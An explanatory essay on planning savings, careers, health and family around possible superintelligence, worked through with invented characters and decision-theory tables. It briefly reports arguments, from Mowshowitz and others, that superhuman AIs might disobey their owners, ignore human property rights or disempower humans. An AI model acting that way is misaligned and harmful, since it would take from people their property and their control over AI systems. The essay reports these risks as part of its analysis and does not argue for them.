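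It isn't clear how much of this is due to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame the rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. But they report that it shrinks when they allow for differences in education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys. They present their results as early warning signs, not as proof that AI is responsible.

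Several other researchers have found no broad effect. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in earnings or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2%, according to the investment company State Street. Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects in the United States.

These results are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the middle of 2026, but much weaker evidence about what full automation would do. In Korinek and Suh's model, early automation can raise wages and later automation can make them collapse, so a healthy job market is compatible with both their best and worst scenarios. Ruth's decades of experience put her in the group that has been safest so far, but she will lose that advantage if machines learn what comes with experience.

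### What the economists take for granted

All these economists simplify the world to get definite answers. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which a machine's owner can't charge more than its work is worth. If one company controlled most of the computing power, it could keep prices high, and Ruth's $5 might not buy what $50 buys now. The models also leave out wars, attempts to change what people want, and machines that disobey their owners or take part in politics.

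The most important assumption is that property rights survive and humans still own the capital. Mowshowitz accepts that if humans keep the capital, stay in control and pay little tax, Trammell and Patel's conclusions about inequality follow by "basic math". But he thinks such a world is very unlikely. If AIs far more capable than us do all the work, he sees no reason to expect them to keep respecting human property claims, and he quotes Yudkowsky making the same point.

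Humans might still keep their property. If people succeeded in designing a superintelligence to obey the law, it would respect property rights. Machines that traded with one another might also want secure property rights, and might find it convenient to let humans share them. Neither argument makes human ownership certain, because people don't yet know how to design such a superintelligence, and machines could protect their own property without protecting ours.

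Humans could also lose majority ownership of capital without any theft. Suppose the law lets AI systems own things, and they start with 1% of all capital. They reinvest all their income, like the thrifty family, so their capital grows by 30% a year. Humans spend half of their income, so their capital grows by 15%. The AI systems will own more than half of all capital in about 38 years. By then humans will be about 200 times richer than they were at the start, and all their property rights may still be intact.

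## How can a person plan when the outcomes cannot all be foreseen?

In the economists' models, Ruth ends up either rich or nearly destitute, depending on who owns the machines. Many people overlook this difference when they argue that superintelligence will either kill everyone or make everyone rich, so savings will be useless in both cases and people may as well spend their money now.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said on a podcast in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away because "it won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expects machines to give everyone an income that buys whatever they want. In a reply, Advisor Perspectives (2026) conceded that nobody needs a pension if AI kills us all. Chow and colleagues apply similar reasoning to interest rates, because people who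 expect either abundance or extinction have less reason to save.

Both halves of the argument are roughly right, but it lists only two outcomes. Superintelligence could also come too late to pay for Ruth's old age, or come in time but enrich only the owners. A contributor to the online discussion *Rational retirement plans* asks what happens to people who expect superintelligence within twenty years and are wrong. They would reach old age with no savings and a habit of spending their whole income. The contributor thinks expecting superintelligence soon might justify saving less, but probably not saving nothing.

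### What one more dollar is worth

If Ruth saves one more dollar, she gives up whatever she would have enjoyed by spending it today. What she gets back depends on how much the dollar grows and how badly she needs it later. Economists call the benefit of a little extra spending its marginal utility. Saving the dollar pays if

the sum over all scenarios of (probability × return × marginal utility) is greater than marginal utility today.

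Under log utility, a common assumption, marginal utility (the benefit from an extra dollar) equals 1 divided by consumption. Consumption here means what a person spends on living. Someone who spends ten times as much as Ruth therefore gets a tenth as much benefit from an extra dollar. If Ruth's consumption today is 1, her marginal utility is also 1.

Her scenarios fall into four groups: catastrophe, shared abundance, narrow ownership and ordinary continuation. The figures below are invented. They leave out inflation and assume that Ruth cares as much about her later life as about today.

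| Scenario | Probability | Return on each dollar saved | Her consumption | Probability × return ÷ consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | Worth nothing | None | 0 |
| Shared abundance | 30% | 2 | 10 | 0.06 |
| Narrow ownership | 20% | 4 | 0.5 | 1.60 |
| Ordinary continuation | 40% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 100% | | | 2.16 |

The sum is more than 1, so Ruth should save more. Each dollar she saves leaves her poorer now and richer later, which makes the next dollar less worth saving. With these figures, she should stop when she has cut her present spending by about 16%.

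If narrow ownership were impossible and its 20% probability went to shared abundance instead, shared abundance would contribute 0.1 and ordinary continuation would still contribute 0.5. The sum would be only 0.6, so Ruth should save less. The answer therefore depends on narrow ownership, which has a probability of only 20% but supplies about three-quarters of the original sum, because her savings would grow most in the world where she was poorest.

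*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* suggests a simpler rule, which is to save a percentage of the usual amount equal to the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole economy, will not arrive before you retire. Ruth would save 40% of the usual amount. This rule treats savings as worthless in every world that AI transforms, which is nearly right for shared abundance but badly wrong for narrow ownership. However, the rule has an exception for people who, like Ruth, expect to lose their jobs to machines soon.

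### Weak points in the calculation

Savings help under narrow ownership only if Ruth can keep them. A contributor to *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* argues that small savers would keep theirs only under a "Goldilocks" level of concentrated power, in which the largest owners could shut billions of people out of the new wealth but could not take the savings of someone with a few shares. This is a serious objection. If Ruth has an even chance of losing everything she has saved, the scenario contributes 0.8 instead of 1.6 and the sum is 1.36, so she should still save more. The answer changes only if her chance of keeping the money falls below about 28%.

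Log utility may also be wrong. If abundance brings new things to buy, such as a treatment for ageing, an extra dollar might be worth as much to Ruth when she is rich as it is now. In the version without narrow ownership, shared abundance would then contribute 1 instead of 0.1, and the sum would rise from 0.6 to 1.5. *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* considers this possibility but guesses that extra money would still be worth less to people as they got richer.

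Ordinary continuation could go worse than the table assumes. Advisor Perspectives describes a future in which AI raises productivity only slowly, the data centres don't pay for themselves and share prices fall for years. Governments would collect less tax and struggle to pay for what they have promised. The article calls the need for saving then "obvious", but savings invested in shares would also shrink, so Ruth would need the money more and get less of it. If the return were 0.7 and her consumption 0.9, this scenario would contribute 0.31 instead of 0.5.

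The return of 4 under narrow ownership assumes that Ruth owns something that gains value when machines take her job. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models such an investment. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves ordinary households' share of it, so they have 25% less to spend. AI companies' dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' grow to only 1.2 times. AI shares therefore pay the most when households most need money, so they partly insure households against the loss.

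The insurance is incomplete because households can't buy founders' private stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. It is also useless if everyone dies. And if other investors want the same protection, they will already have pushed up the price. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen reports that one proposition, about blocking AI development, is wrong as written, but the argument about shares doesn't depend on it.

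Saving might help Ruth without helping people in general. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which machines replace all workers and richer households get control of more of the machines' labour. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer when this happens gets 10% more of that labour. Every household therefore has a reason to save more than its neighbours, but if they all do, nobody gets ahead and all of them have consumed less.

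### When the probabilities are guesses

The percentages in Ruth's table are invented, and the record of past forecasters gives her little hope of finding good ones. Researchers call her situation deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, which model of the world to use, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad each would be.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organization RAND, reports that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 well-known commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmissions. Another thought that rising productivity would make three hours a long day's work. Nobody in 1893 could have known which prediction to believe.

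They suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. Ruth's decision changes when the sum falls to 1. If she moves probability from narrow ownership to shared abundance, this happens when narrow ownership has a chance of about 5%. If she is sure only that its chance is between 10% and 40%, she doesn't need an exact figure, because that whole range is above 5%. If her range is 2% to 20%, the sum could be anything from 0.76 to 2.16, and she needs another way to choose.

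Lempert and colleagues propose robust decision making, which means choosing a plan that does reasonably well in many futures instead of the best plan for one. They measure a plan's regret in each future, which is how far it falls short of the best plan for that future. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

Ruth can try this with three plans: spend 10% more now, change nothing, or spend 10% less and save the difference. She can score each plan by multiplying her consumption now by her consumption later, which ranks plans in the same order as log utility. In a catastrophe, only consumption now counts. Under narrow ownership, spending less gives her 0.9 now and 0.9 later, for a score of 0.81. Changing nothing scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its regret is the percentage by which it falls short of 0.81, or 38%.

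| Scenario | Regret if she spends 10% more | Regret if she changes nothing | Regret if she spends 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Shared abundance | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| Narrow ownership | 86% | 38% | 0% |
| Ordinary continuation | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Worst case | 86% | 38% | 18% |

Spending less has the smallest worst case, and Ruth didn't need probabilities to find this out. But if she spends less, she gives up some pleasure in the two scenarios where saving turns out to be unnecessary, which have a combined chance of 40% in her original table.

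The method also depends heavily on which scenarios she lists. If she leaves out narrow ownership, the worst cases become 5%, 9% and 18%, and spending more looks best. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it zero probability. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based only on the worst case can give far too much weight to unlikely disasters. They therefore use computers to test plans against hundreds to millions of scenarios, look for those where a promising plan fails, and then ask people whether they are willing to take that risk.

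They tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed policy did well across their scenarios. The most promising plan set environmental targets for the next ten years, adjusted policy every year to meet them, and relaxed the effort if it cost too much. They then asked colleagues to invent surprises and tested the plan against those too.

Robust plans don't suit everyone. An entrepreneur who would risk almost anything for a fortune may care most about the few futures where they could make one. Ruth, who rents her flat and supports her father, has more to lose from a bad outcome than to gain from a very good one.

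### Plans that can change

The environmental plan worked well partly because people could revise it. Keeping options open is valuable when useful information is likely to arrive before the decision has to be final.

Suppose a training course costs $8,000. It will bring Ruth $20,000 in extra pay if her bookkeeping job disappears, and nothing if it doesn't. She thinks the chances are even, so signing up today is worth $10,000 − $8,000, or $2,000 on average. For $1,000 the college will hold a place for a year. If she will know by then whether her job is disappearing, she can pay for the course only if she needs it, so waiting is worth half of $12,000, minus the $1,000 fee, or $5,000 on average. But if she would know no more in a year than she does now, the fee would be wasted.

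Waiting can also become a habit. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be flexible in order to put off a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. Some options disappear while people wait. For example, workers who want to bargain over who will own the machines have to do it while employers still need them.

A signpost is an event that a planner chooses in advance as a reason to change the plan. Lempert and colleagues take the idea from James Dewar, also of RAND, who combined signposts with actions to make a good future more likely and actions to limit the damage from a bad one. Choosing the signpost beforehand matters because people can nearly always explain away bad news once it arrives.

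A person can easily choose a signpost that makes no difference. Suppose Ruth watches whether AI companies win a large tax exemption. She thinks they have an 80% chance of winning it if narrow ownership lies ahead and a 30% chance otherwise. Her estimate for narrow ownership should then rise from 20% to 40% if they win and fall to about 7% if they don't. If the other scenarios keep their relative probabilities, her savings sum is about 3.6 after a win and 1.2 after a loss. Both are above 1, so she should save more either way, and the news could change only how much more.

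Even with useful signposts, early ones cause more false alarms and late ones leave less time to act. If Ruth quits her job at the first report of faster AI research, she may lose years of pay over a false alarm.

### Choices that change the chooser

All these methods assume that Ruth knows what she will value later. The philosopher L. A. Paul challenges this assumption in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned in any other way and change what they care about. In Paul's best-known example, a person gets the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say it is wonderful, but their tastes changed when they became vampires. Having a first child is a more ordinary case. Paul argues that people can't make such a choice rationally by imagining how each life would feel, because they can't know what the new life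 is like until they are living it.

Ruth would face this problem if somebody offered to make her superhuman. Vinge had the same problem with his hope of living forever, since he expected he would have to become something much greater than himself.

One reply to Paul is that Ruth could ask people who have been through the change, just as a couple can look at surveys of parents. Their answers are good evidence about many experiences, but the first superhumans would have nobody to ask. Later customers would face the vampire problem, because the treatment might make people pleased with whatever had happened to them. People who had been treated would then recommend it even if it had destroyed everything they used to love.

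Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. That may be enough for a curious person with little to lose, but it gives Ruth no way to weigh the discovery against the risk that she would stop caring about her father.

Few of Ruth's decisions are like this. She will need food and heating under almost any values she might come to have, and money would be useful under most of them. Paul's argument is a much stronger objection to accepting a permanent change to her mind than to opening a savings account. It is also a reason to prefer changes she can try in small steps and reverse, although a step could remove her wish to reverse it.

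### Effects that nobody can trace

People who want to help others as well as themselves have a further problem, because the unforeseen effects of helping could easily matter more than the help itself. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses this in *Cluelessness*. If you stop to help an old woman across the road, you slightly delay both her and yourself, and then everyone the two of you meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will change which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your stopping.

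Greaves argues that such unforeseen effects don't fade or cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each make the world better or worse by one unit, with equal chances, the total will typically be around 80 or 100 units away from zero. But you have no more reason to think that stopping will lead to a future dictator than that walking on will. The unknown effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of either choice, and you can decide by the effects you can foresee.

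Greaves finds a harder problem where people have real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, charities that give out bednets save children from malaria. Their survival also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. Nobody can assume that these arguments balance.

Ruth has a similar problem if she buys AI shares to protect herself. Her money might help a careful company stay ahead of a careless one, or it might speed up a dangerous race. Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should use a range of probabilities instead of one figure. The most permissive rule she considers accepts a choice unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every point in the range. If Ruth's range for narrow ownership is 2% to 20%, this rule allows her to save either more or less. Andreas Mogensen's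 *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that such a rule conflicts with many of the priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a 2026 forum essay, replies that a question can be very hard without being hopeless. People are clueless in the philosophical sense only if they could not form any reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. The essay also suggests that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good distant ones. Its main example is nuclear war, which most people would confidently expect to be bad in both the short and the long run.

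A critic in the comments asks why anyone should trust that confidence. The critic argues that people are right to believe jumping off a cliff is deadly because those who believed otherwise died, but nothing similar has ever corrected people's beliefs about the effects of a war over millions of years. The author replies that any belief can be challenged this way, including the belief that the future will resemble the past, so at some point people have to rely on judgement.

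The critic has the better argument about the very distant future, but this matters little for most personal planning. If Ruth saves too little, she will find out, and so will people around her who did the same. She can learn much less about whether her choices will improve the world in a thousand years, so she has good reason to be modest about plans that depend on such distant effects.

### Planning for worlds where the choice matters

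People who argue that saving is pointless consider only the worlds in which savings make little difference. Others plan only for the worlds in which their choices matter. This is sound if those choices make no difference at all in the worlds they ignore.

A card player who can win only if the next card is a heart should play as though it will be, because without a heart the player loses anyway. But this is no reason to bet more. A bigger bet loses more money if the card isn't a heart, so the player has to consider that possibility before raising.

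Ruth can use the same test. If she is choosing between two investments that cost the same, she can ignore catastrophe, because it would make both worthless. But it does affect how much she should invest, because in a catastrophe she would have been better off spending the money. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% and the other three scenarios share the remaining 40% in their original proportions. The savings sum is then 0.96, so she should save very slightly less. If she ignored catastrophe and divided all the probability among the other three, she would get 2.4 and save a good deal more.

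Planning for a favourable world becomes wishful thinking when people forget how unlikely that world is. Suppose a campaigner has a plan that works only if takeoff is slow, governments cooperate, the leading company is honest and the public pays attention. If each condition has an even chance and they are independent, all four will hold about 6% of the time. If the plan does 10 units of good when it works, it averages about 0.6 units, which is less than the 1 unit averaged by a less ambitious plan that does 2 units of good half the time.

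## What would a personal plan contain?

Several people who expect superintelligence have published advice for everyone else, and they disagree about some of the biggest decisions. *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023) contains one of the fullest lists and includes a warning in capital letters that none of it is investment advice. We can try out the advice on Martin, an invented American, whose choices are not investment advice either.

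Martin is 35 and handles insurance claims for $75,000 a year. He has $25,000 in a retirement account and $3,000 in the bank. He rents a flat in Columbus, Ohio, with his partner Jo, who is 34, and they have no children yet. He rides a motorcycle at weekends. His grandmother is 88. For Martin, the Singularity means the arrival of superintelligence during his lifetime.

### Saving and debt

Musk's claim that retirement savings won't matter depends on fast progress. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* quotes him as saying, "We're in the singularity." In June, as SpaceX's stock market listing made him the world's first trillionaire, he was still predicting that money would stop mattering (Rogelberg, 2026). His wealth doesn't make him wrong, but unlike Martin,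 he could afford to be.

Martin saves $7,500 a year. If his savings grow by 4% a year after inflation, he will have about $502,000 at 65. If he stops saving now and Musk is wrong, he will have about $81,000. If he notices the mistake after ten years and starts saving again, he will have about $304,000.

The blogger Jeff Kaufman starts from nearly the same premise as Musk but keeps saving. In *Personal AI Planning*, he writes that extremely capable AI would probably turn out very well or very badly whatever he did with his money. His personal choices therefore matter most if AI proves only about as important as the internet. Both men overlook narrow ownership, but the oversight is much less dangerous for Kaufman because his savings might help him in that case too.

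Mowshowitz recommends saving most of what it would make sense to save without AI. He recalls that the RAND employees who planned for nuclear war didn't pay into their retirement accounts, because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He also points out that an American can empty a retirement account in about a week by paying tax and a 10% penalty. Suppose Martin pays 22% tax on the last dollars of his salary and would pay 12% after losing his job. If he withdrew the money then, he would pay 12% tax plus the 10% penalty, or 22%, the same as if he had never put it in.

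In *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, the researcher John-Clark Levin, who expects AGI within a decade, advises people in their thirties or younger to "take the Italy trip", for the usual reason that they will probably end up either rich or dead. A reader, Eli, objected that $1,000 invested today might become $1 million by 2040, when there could be much better things to buy. Levin replied that people can't usually expect such returns once they allow for catastrophes and for governments that share wealth in other ways. He also supports keeping an emergency fund.

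Levin prices the trip to Italy at $7,500, which is what Martin saves in a year. If he goes and the Singularity never comes, he will have about $24,000 less at 65, or 5% of his expected savings. He can afford that once, and perhaps twice. Following Musk's advice to stop saving would cost him more than four-fifths of his expected savings, so Levin's argument supports the holiday much better than it supports giving up saving.

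In Maresca's 2025 model, even certainty about the Singularity wouldn't settle how much to save, because that also depends on how strongly people's wealth determines their share of the machines' labour. A number called λ (lambda) sets the strength of this link. In the main version λ is 1, and a household's share rises in proportion to its wealth. If λ is 2, a household that is 10% richer gets 21% more labour, and if λ is 4, it gets 46% more. When λ is 1, households start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. When λ is 0, everyone gets the same share, and households spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years.

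Nobody knows what λ would be. In the model, competition for machine labour also raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, from about 3% without it. Real rates in 2026 are far lower, so savers in general don't seem to be competing like this yet.

Todd (2024) suggests in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* that long-term, fixed-rate loans may pay off in an AI boom. If someone borrows at 6% and interest rates later rise to 12%, they can earn more on their savings than they pay on the loan. Mowshowitz accepts a mortgage but advises against other large debts. Someone who intends to repay a loan due in 2033 has to start preparing now, so the loan gives them little extra to spend.

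Even a mortgage could hurt Martin if he lost his job before the boom made him richer. A 30-year loan of $300,000 at 6% costs about $1,800 a month, and his $3,000 in the bank would cover one payment. He should build up a reserve first.

### Investments

Some well-off people in Silicon Valley fear that they have only a few years to get rich before everyone without a fortune joins a "permanent underclass". Scott Alexander replies in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could live as well as they do now if 1% of the new wealth were shared out, because that 1% would be about as much as the whole economy today. In the United States, charity already redistributes about 2% of income and government about 25%.

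This is a good answer to the fear that only the very rich will live well, but it assumes that ordinary shares grow as fast as the economy. If companies that Martin can't invest in take most of the gains, his $25,000 might grow only tenfold, to $250,000. That would buy plenty of machine-made goods, but perhaps not a house where he wants to live. Alexander also accepts that people in the first industries to lose jobs may have a very bad time before the growth arrives. An insurance claims handler could easily be one of them, and Alexander thinks savings are worth having for that period.

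In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), L Rudolf L worries more about power than about poverty. People with money now struggle to hire the best talent. Blue Origin, for example, fell behind SpaceX despite having far more funding for most of its history. Once anyone who can pay for chips can copy the best AI researcher, money will buy results directly, and people who start with only talent will have little chance of catching up. Alexander summarizes the consequence in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*: everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so today's inequalities will stay fixed. If Martin's neighbour has ten times his savings now, the neighbour will still have ten times as much when both are millionaires.

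All of these arguments assume that humans will be able to live comfortably off an AI economy because they own the capital. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that this is possible but unlikely to happen by default once AIs compete with one another. Martin can't protect himself against that risk by choosing different shares.

Alexander advises against putting 75% of one's money into a single company such as Google. If Martin did so and the shares fell by 80%, he would lose 60% of his savings. A fund that holds the whole stock market already includes the large technology companies, and it would lose less if AI disappointed investors. Mowshowitz thinks it is wrong to buy shares in AI companies that might run short of money, because the investment speeds up a technology he considers dangerous. He makes an exception for most of the technology giants, which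 have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they can build.

### Work and training

In 2023 Mowshowitz told people not to abandon their jobs yet, since earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear had been wrong. He also recommended learning to code. That advice looks weaker now that AI can finish programming tasks that take a person many hours, and it shows how quickly advice about particular skills can go out of date.

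Todd (2025) argues in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* that AI lowers the value of skills it has and raises the value of skills it lacks, so average wages will rise before they fall. Levin expects the safest jobs to depend on human relationships, and advises people to become better liked and more widely trusted. Both pieces of advice favour Martin's work with upset customers and disputed claims over his routine paperwork.

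A complete change of career is a bigger gamble. Suppose Martin leaves his job for a two-year nursing course. The fees are $20,000 and he gives up $150,000 in salary, so the course costs him $170,000. Nursing pays the same as his present job, and if that job disappeared and he hadn't retrained, he would earn nothing.

| When his old job disappears | When machines replace nurses | Gain or loss from retraining |
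|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | After 10 years | $205,000 gain |
| After 5 years | After 7 years | $20,000 loss |
| Never | Never | $170,000 loss |

The result depends on the gap between two dates that nobody can forecast well. Evening classes or a move to another department would protect him less, but he would give up far less if he turned out not to need the protection.

L Rudolf L would be sad if a reader responded to his essay by taking a job in finance. He thinks the years before AGI may be people's last chance to achieve something extraordinary by their own work, so they should be ambitious. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander's earlier post about the underclass, makes a similar appeal. Its example is Saint Veronica, whom people still honour because she gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, while everyone has forgotten the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem.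 Alexander wrote the post for people who are already comfortable, but Martin has to cover his rent before he can think about how he will be remembered.

### Health and survival

Levin argues that if medicine is about to make lives much longer, dangerous hobbies reduce life expectancy by more than people think. Suppose a year of motorcycling gives Martin a 1 in 1,500 chance of dying. If he otherwise has 45 years left, he loses an average of 11 days of life for each year of riding. If he would otherwise live to 200, he loses 40 days. With a one-in-five chance of the longer life, he loses about 17 days.

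So the forecast changes the size of the loss, but riding shortens his expected life with or without a Singularity. Most health advice also applies in either case. *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI*, another commentator's personal list, begins with "Stay alive" and recommends exercise, healthy eating, and no alcohol or smoking, as a doctor might without considering AI.

Levin's advice to treat a doctor's "never" as "not for 5–20 years" depends much more on the forecast. He expects most paralysed people who are middle-aged or younger to walk again, and thinks patients should often put staying alive ahead of risky attempts at a cure. This could save someone from a dangerous operation, but if the new treatments never arrive, a patient who turned down an operation that would have worked may have lost their best chance of recovery.

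Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, recommends preparing for the "messy middle", where things go badly wrong but preparation can still help. A bunker would be useless against a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead, and nobody needs one if life goes on as normal. Pandemics and cyberattacks made worse by AI fall between these extremes. Norman suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation, then returning to more useful work.

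*Practical Preparedness Checklist* (Torres, 2026), written for a university course on AI, lists supplies for three to seven days, including food, drinking water, and small banknotes in case cards stop working. Levin adds copies of photographs and other irreplaceable files on an offline drive. These supplies would be just as useful after a storm or an ordinary power cut, so Martin loses little by buying them even if AI never causes a disaster.

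### Children and relationships

The sharpest disagreement is about children. Levin tells people not to rush to have them, because he expects fertility treatment in the 2030s to make having a baby in one's forties about as routine as having one in one's thirties is now. Mowshowitz thinks people should have children even if the world may end, since a short life is better than none and children make their parents' lives better. Norman agrees with more than half of Levin's list and disagrees most with this item, though he wants to think more before having children himself.

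Levin has a good reason to wait that doesn't depend on AI, which is that people in a hurry may settle for the wrong partner. But Martin and Jo are already happy together. If they want children and wait ten years for a treatment that doesn't arrive, they may never be able to have any. If they don't wait and Levin is right, they will have had a child a few years earlier than necessary. So his forecast isn't a good reason for them to delay, though they might have other reasons.

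Levin also recommends spending more time with elderly relatives, who may die before longevity medicine can help them. This is good advice even if he is wrong about the medicine. Martin's grandmother is 88, and he will probably have few years left with her in any scenario.

### Where to live

If governments share the wealth from AI, they may do so only with their own citizens. L Rudolf L fears something like a worldwide caste system based on country of birth, with even less migration than now, because rich countries would no longer need foreign workers. Todd therefore recommends citizenship of a country likely to control AI wealth, such as the United States or a close ally, and suggests that people who want to emigrate do so before an intelligence explosion.

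Martin is already American, so this requires nothing of him. It could matter a great deal to a person in a poorer country, but that person may have no legal way to move. Someone who does move could give up their family and career for a payment that never comes.

Todd's other suggestion, a safe place outside the cities, would help in a war or a severe pandemic. But if Martin's friends all live in Columbus, it conflicts with Todd's advice to build a supportive community and Levin's advice to know more people. A cheaper version would be to arrange with Jo's parents, who live on a farm, for the couple to stay there for a few weeks in an emergency.

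### Trying to affect the outcome

Martin can't buy protection against machines that ignore property rights, or against a government that no longer needs its citizens. He can only help prevent these outcomes. Like Kulveit and colleagues, L Rudolf L expects people to lose influence once states no longer need their work, so he wants them to secure lasting guarantees before that happens.

Suppose 100,000 people campaign for a law that gives every American a share of the income from AI, and together they raise its chance of passing by one percentage point. On average, each campaigner has raised that chance, and so their own chance of receiving the income, by one in ten million. Across 340 million Americans, that does as much good as securing the income for 34 people. So Martin has a strong reason to join if he cares about other people, but almost none if he only wants to protect himself.

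People who try to help can also do harm, and Mowshowitz warns that those who go to work in AI to make it safer usually end up making it more powerful. Donating is simpler. Kaufman writes in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that his household gave away 81% of its income in 2025. It still put $4,300 a month into retirement accounts, but it drew heavily on other savings. If Martin gave 81%, he would have $14,250 left before tax. He could instead give 1% of his income and some of his evenings.

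Levin makes one recommendation that could harm people who don't follow it. He advises against making painful sacrifices for the environment, on the grounds that AGI will provide much better tools for repairing it in the 2030s and 2040s. If those tools don't arrive, they too will have to live with the extra pollution.

### What Martin can do without a forecast

*How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* suggests writing down a plan without carrying out all of it, since someone who cashes in their savings because of a wrong prediction could face a terrible future. Martin can take steps now that help in most scenarios, and leave others until he has better reason to believe the forecasts behind them.

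| Step | Where it helps most | Cost if the Singularity never comes | Depends on one forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep three months' spending ($12,000) in cash | Any scenario in which he loses his job | About $360 a year, if shares earn three percentage points more | No |
| Keep saving in a broad fund | Ordinary continuation; narrow ownership, if he can keep his property | None, since he will need a pension | No |
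| Store a week's supplies and an offline backup | Disasters that people can survive | About $300 | No |
| Sell the motorcycle | Every scenario except an early catastrophe | Some enjoyment | No |
| Stop saving for retirement | Shared abundance or catastrophe | About $421,000 at 65 | Yes |
| Put most of his savings into AI shares | Narrow ownership, if he can keep his property | Possibly most of his savings | Yes |
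| Put off having children until his forties | Rapid medical progress | Possibly having no children | Yes |
| Leave his job to retrain | Machines replace him long before they replace nurses | $170,000 | Yes |

The steps that depend on one forecast are also the hardest to reverse. Someone sure of the forecast might still choose them, but would need to be much surer than the record of past forecasters justifies.

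### Life without work

If the forecasts of abundance come true, Martin will have a problem that savings can't solve. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Musk's own warning that people who get everything they want may face a crisis of meaning, because their jobs won't matter. Musk has also compared future work to growing vegetables in the garden, which some people enjoy even though going to the shop is easier.

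In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom examines this problem by imagining a world that has solved its practical and political problems. He distinguishes two ways human effort could become unnecessary. In the shallow version, machines do all paid work and people fill their time with hobbies, exercise, study and children. In the deep version, those activities lose their practical point too. A pill keeps people as fit as running would, a machine can put knowledge straight into their brains, and robots raise children better than parents do.

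Bostrom thinks people could still have good lives. They could feel far more pleasure than anyone does now, and pay attention to things that deserve it, such as beauty. They could do activities for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and that people in utopia would have only games left to do. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, for example, but the game requires hitting it with a club. Other people can also provide a purpose. If Jo wants a song that Martin has written himself, Martin has a reason to write one even if a machine could write a better one.

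Some people doubt that this is enough. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that anyone who lived forever with the same character would eventually run out of things worth doing. Bostrom's utopians could avoid boredom by altering their own minds, but then Martin would have to decide whether the contented person at the end was still him. L Rudolf L objects instead to imagined futures in which people solve everything once and for all. Even in the best case, he expects a static society like a much richer Norway, where ordinary people can be ambitious only within their own social circle, which won't satisfy someone who wants to cure a disease.

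That is a real loss, but it would affect few people directly. Most people today will never cure a disease, and many already find purpose in family and friends. Alexander adds that wealth is only one kind of status, and people admire the singer Dolly Parton and the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai for different reasons.

The change might also come gradually. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen said he saw powerful AI as a continuum rather than a single point. Martin's reasons for working might then disappear one at a time, leaving him years to find other things to do.

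Martin could start now. Levin recommends learning to enjoy slow activities such as gardening, painting and long conversations before AI makes quick entertainment even harder to resist. Mowshowitz warns that living only for fun feels empty after a few months, though he is describing people who dread the future, and Bostrom's utopians wouldn't dread it. Martin could test this by taking a month of unpaid leave, which would cost him $6,250 in salary. He would learn something useful about retirement even if the Singularity never came.
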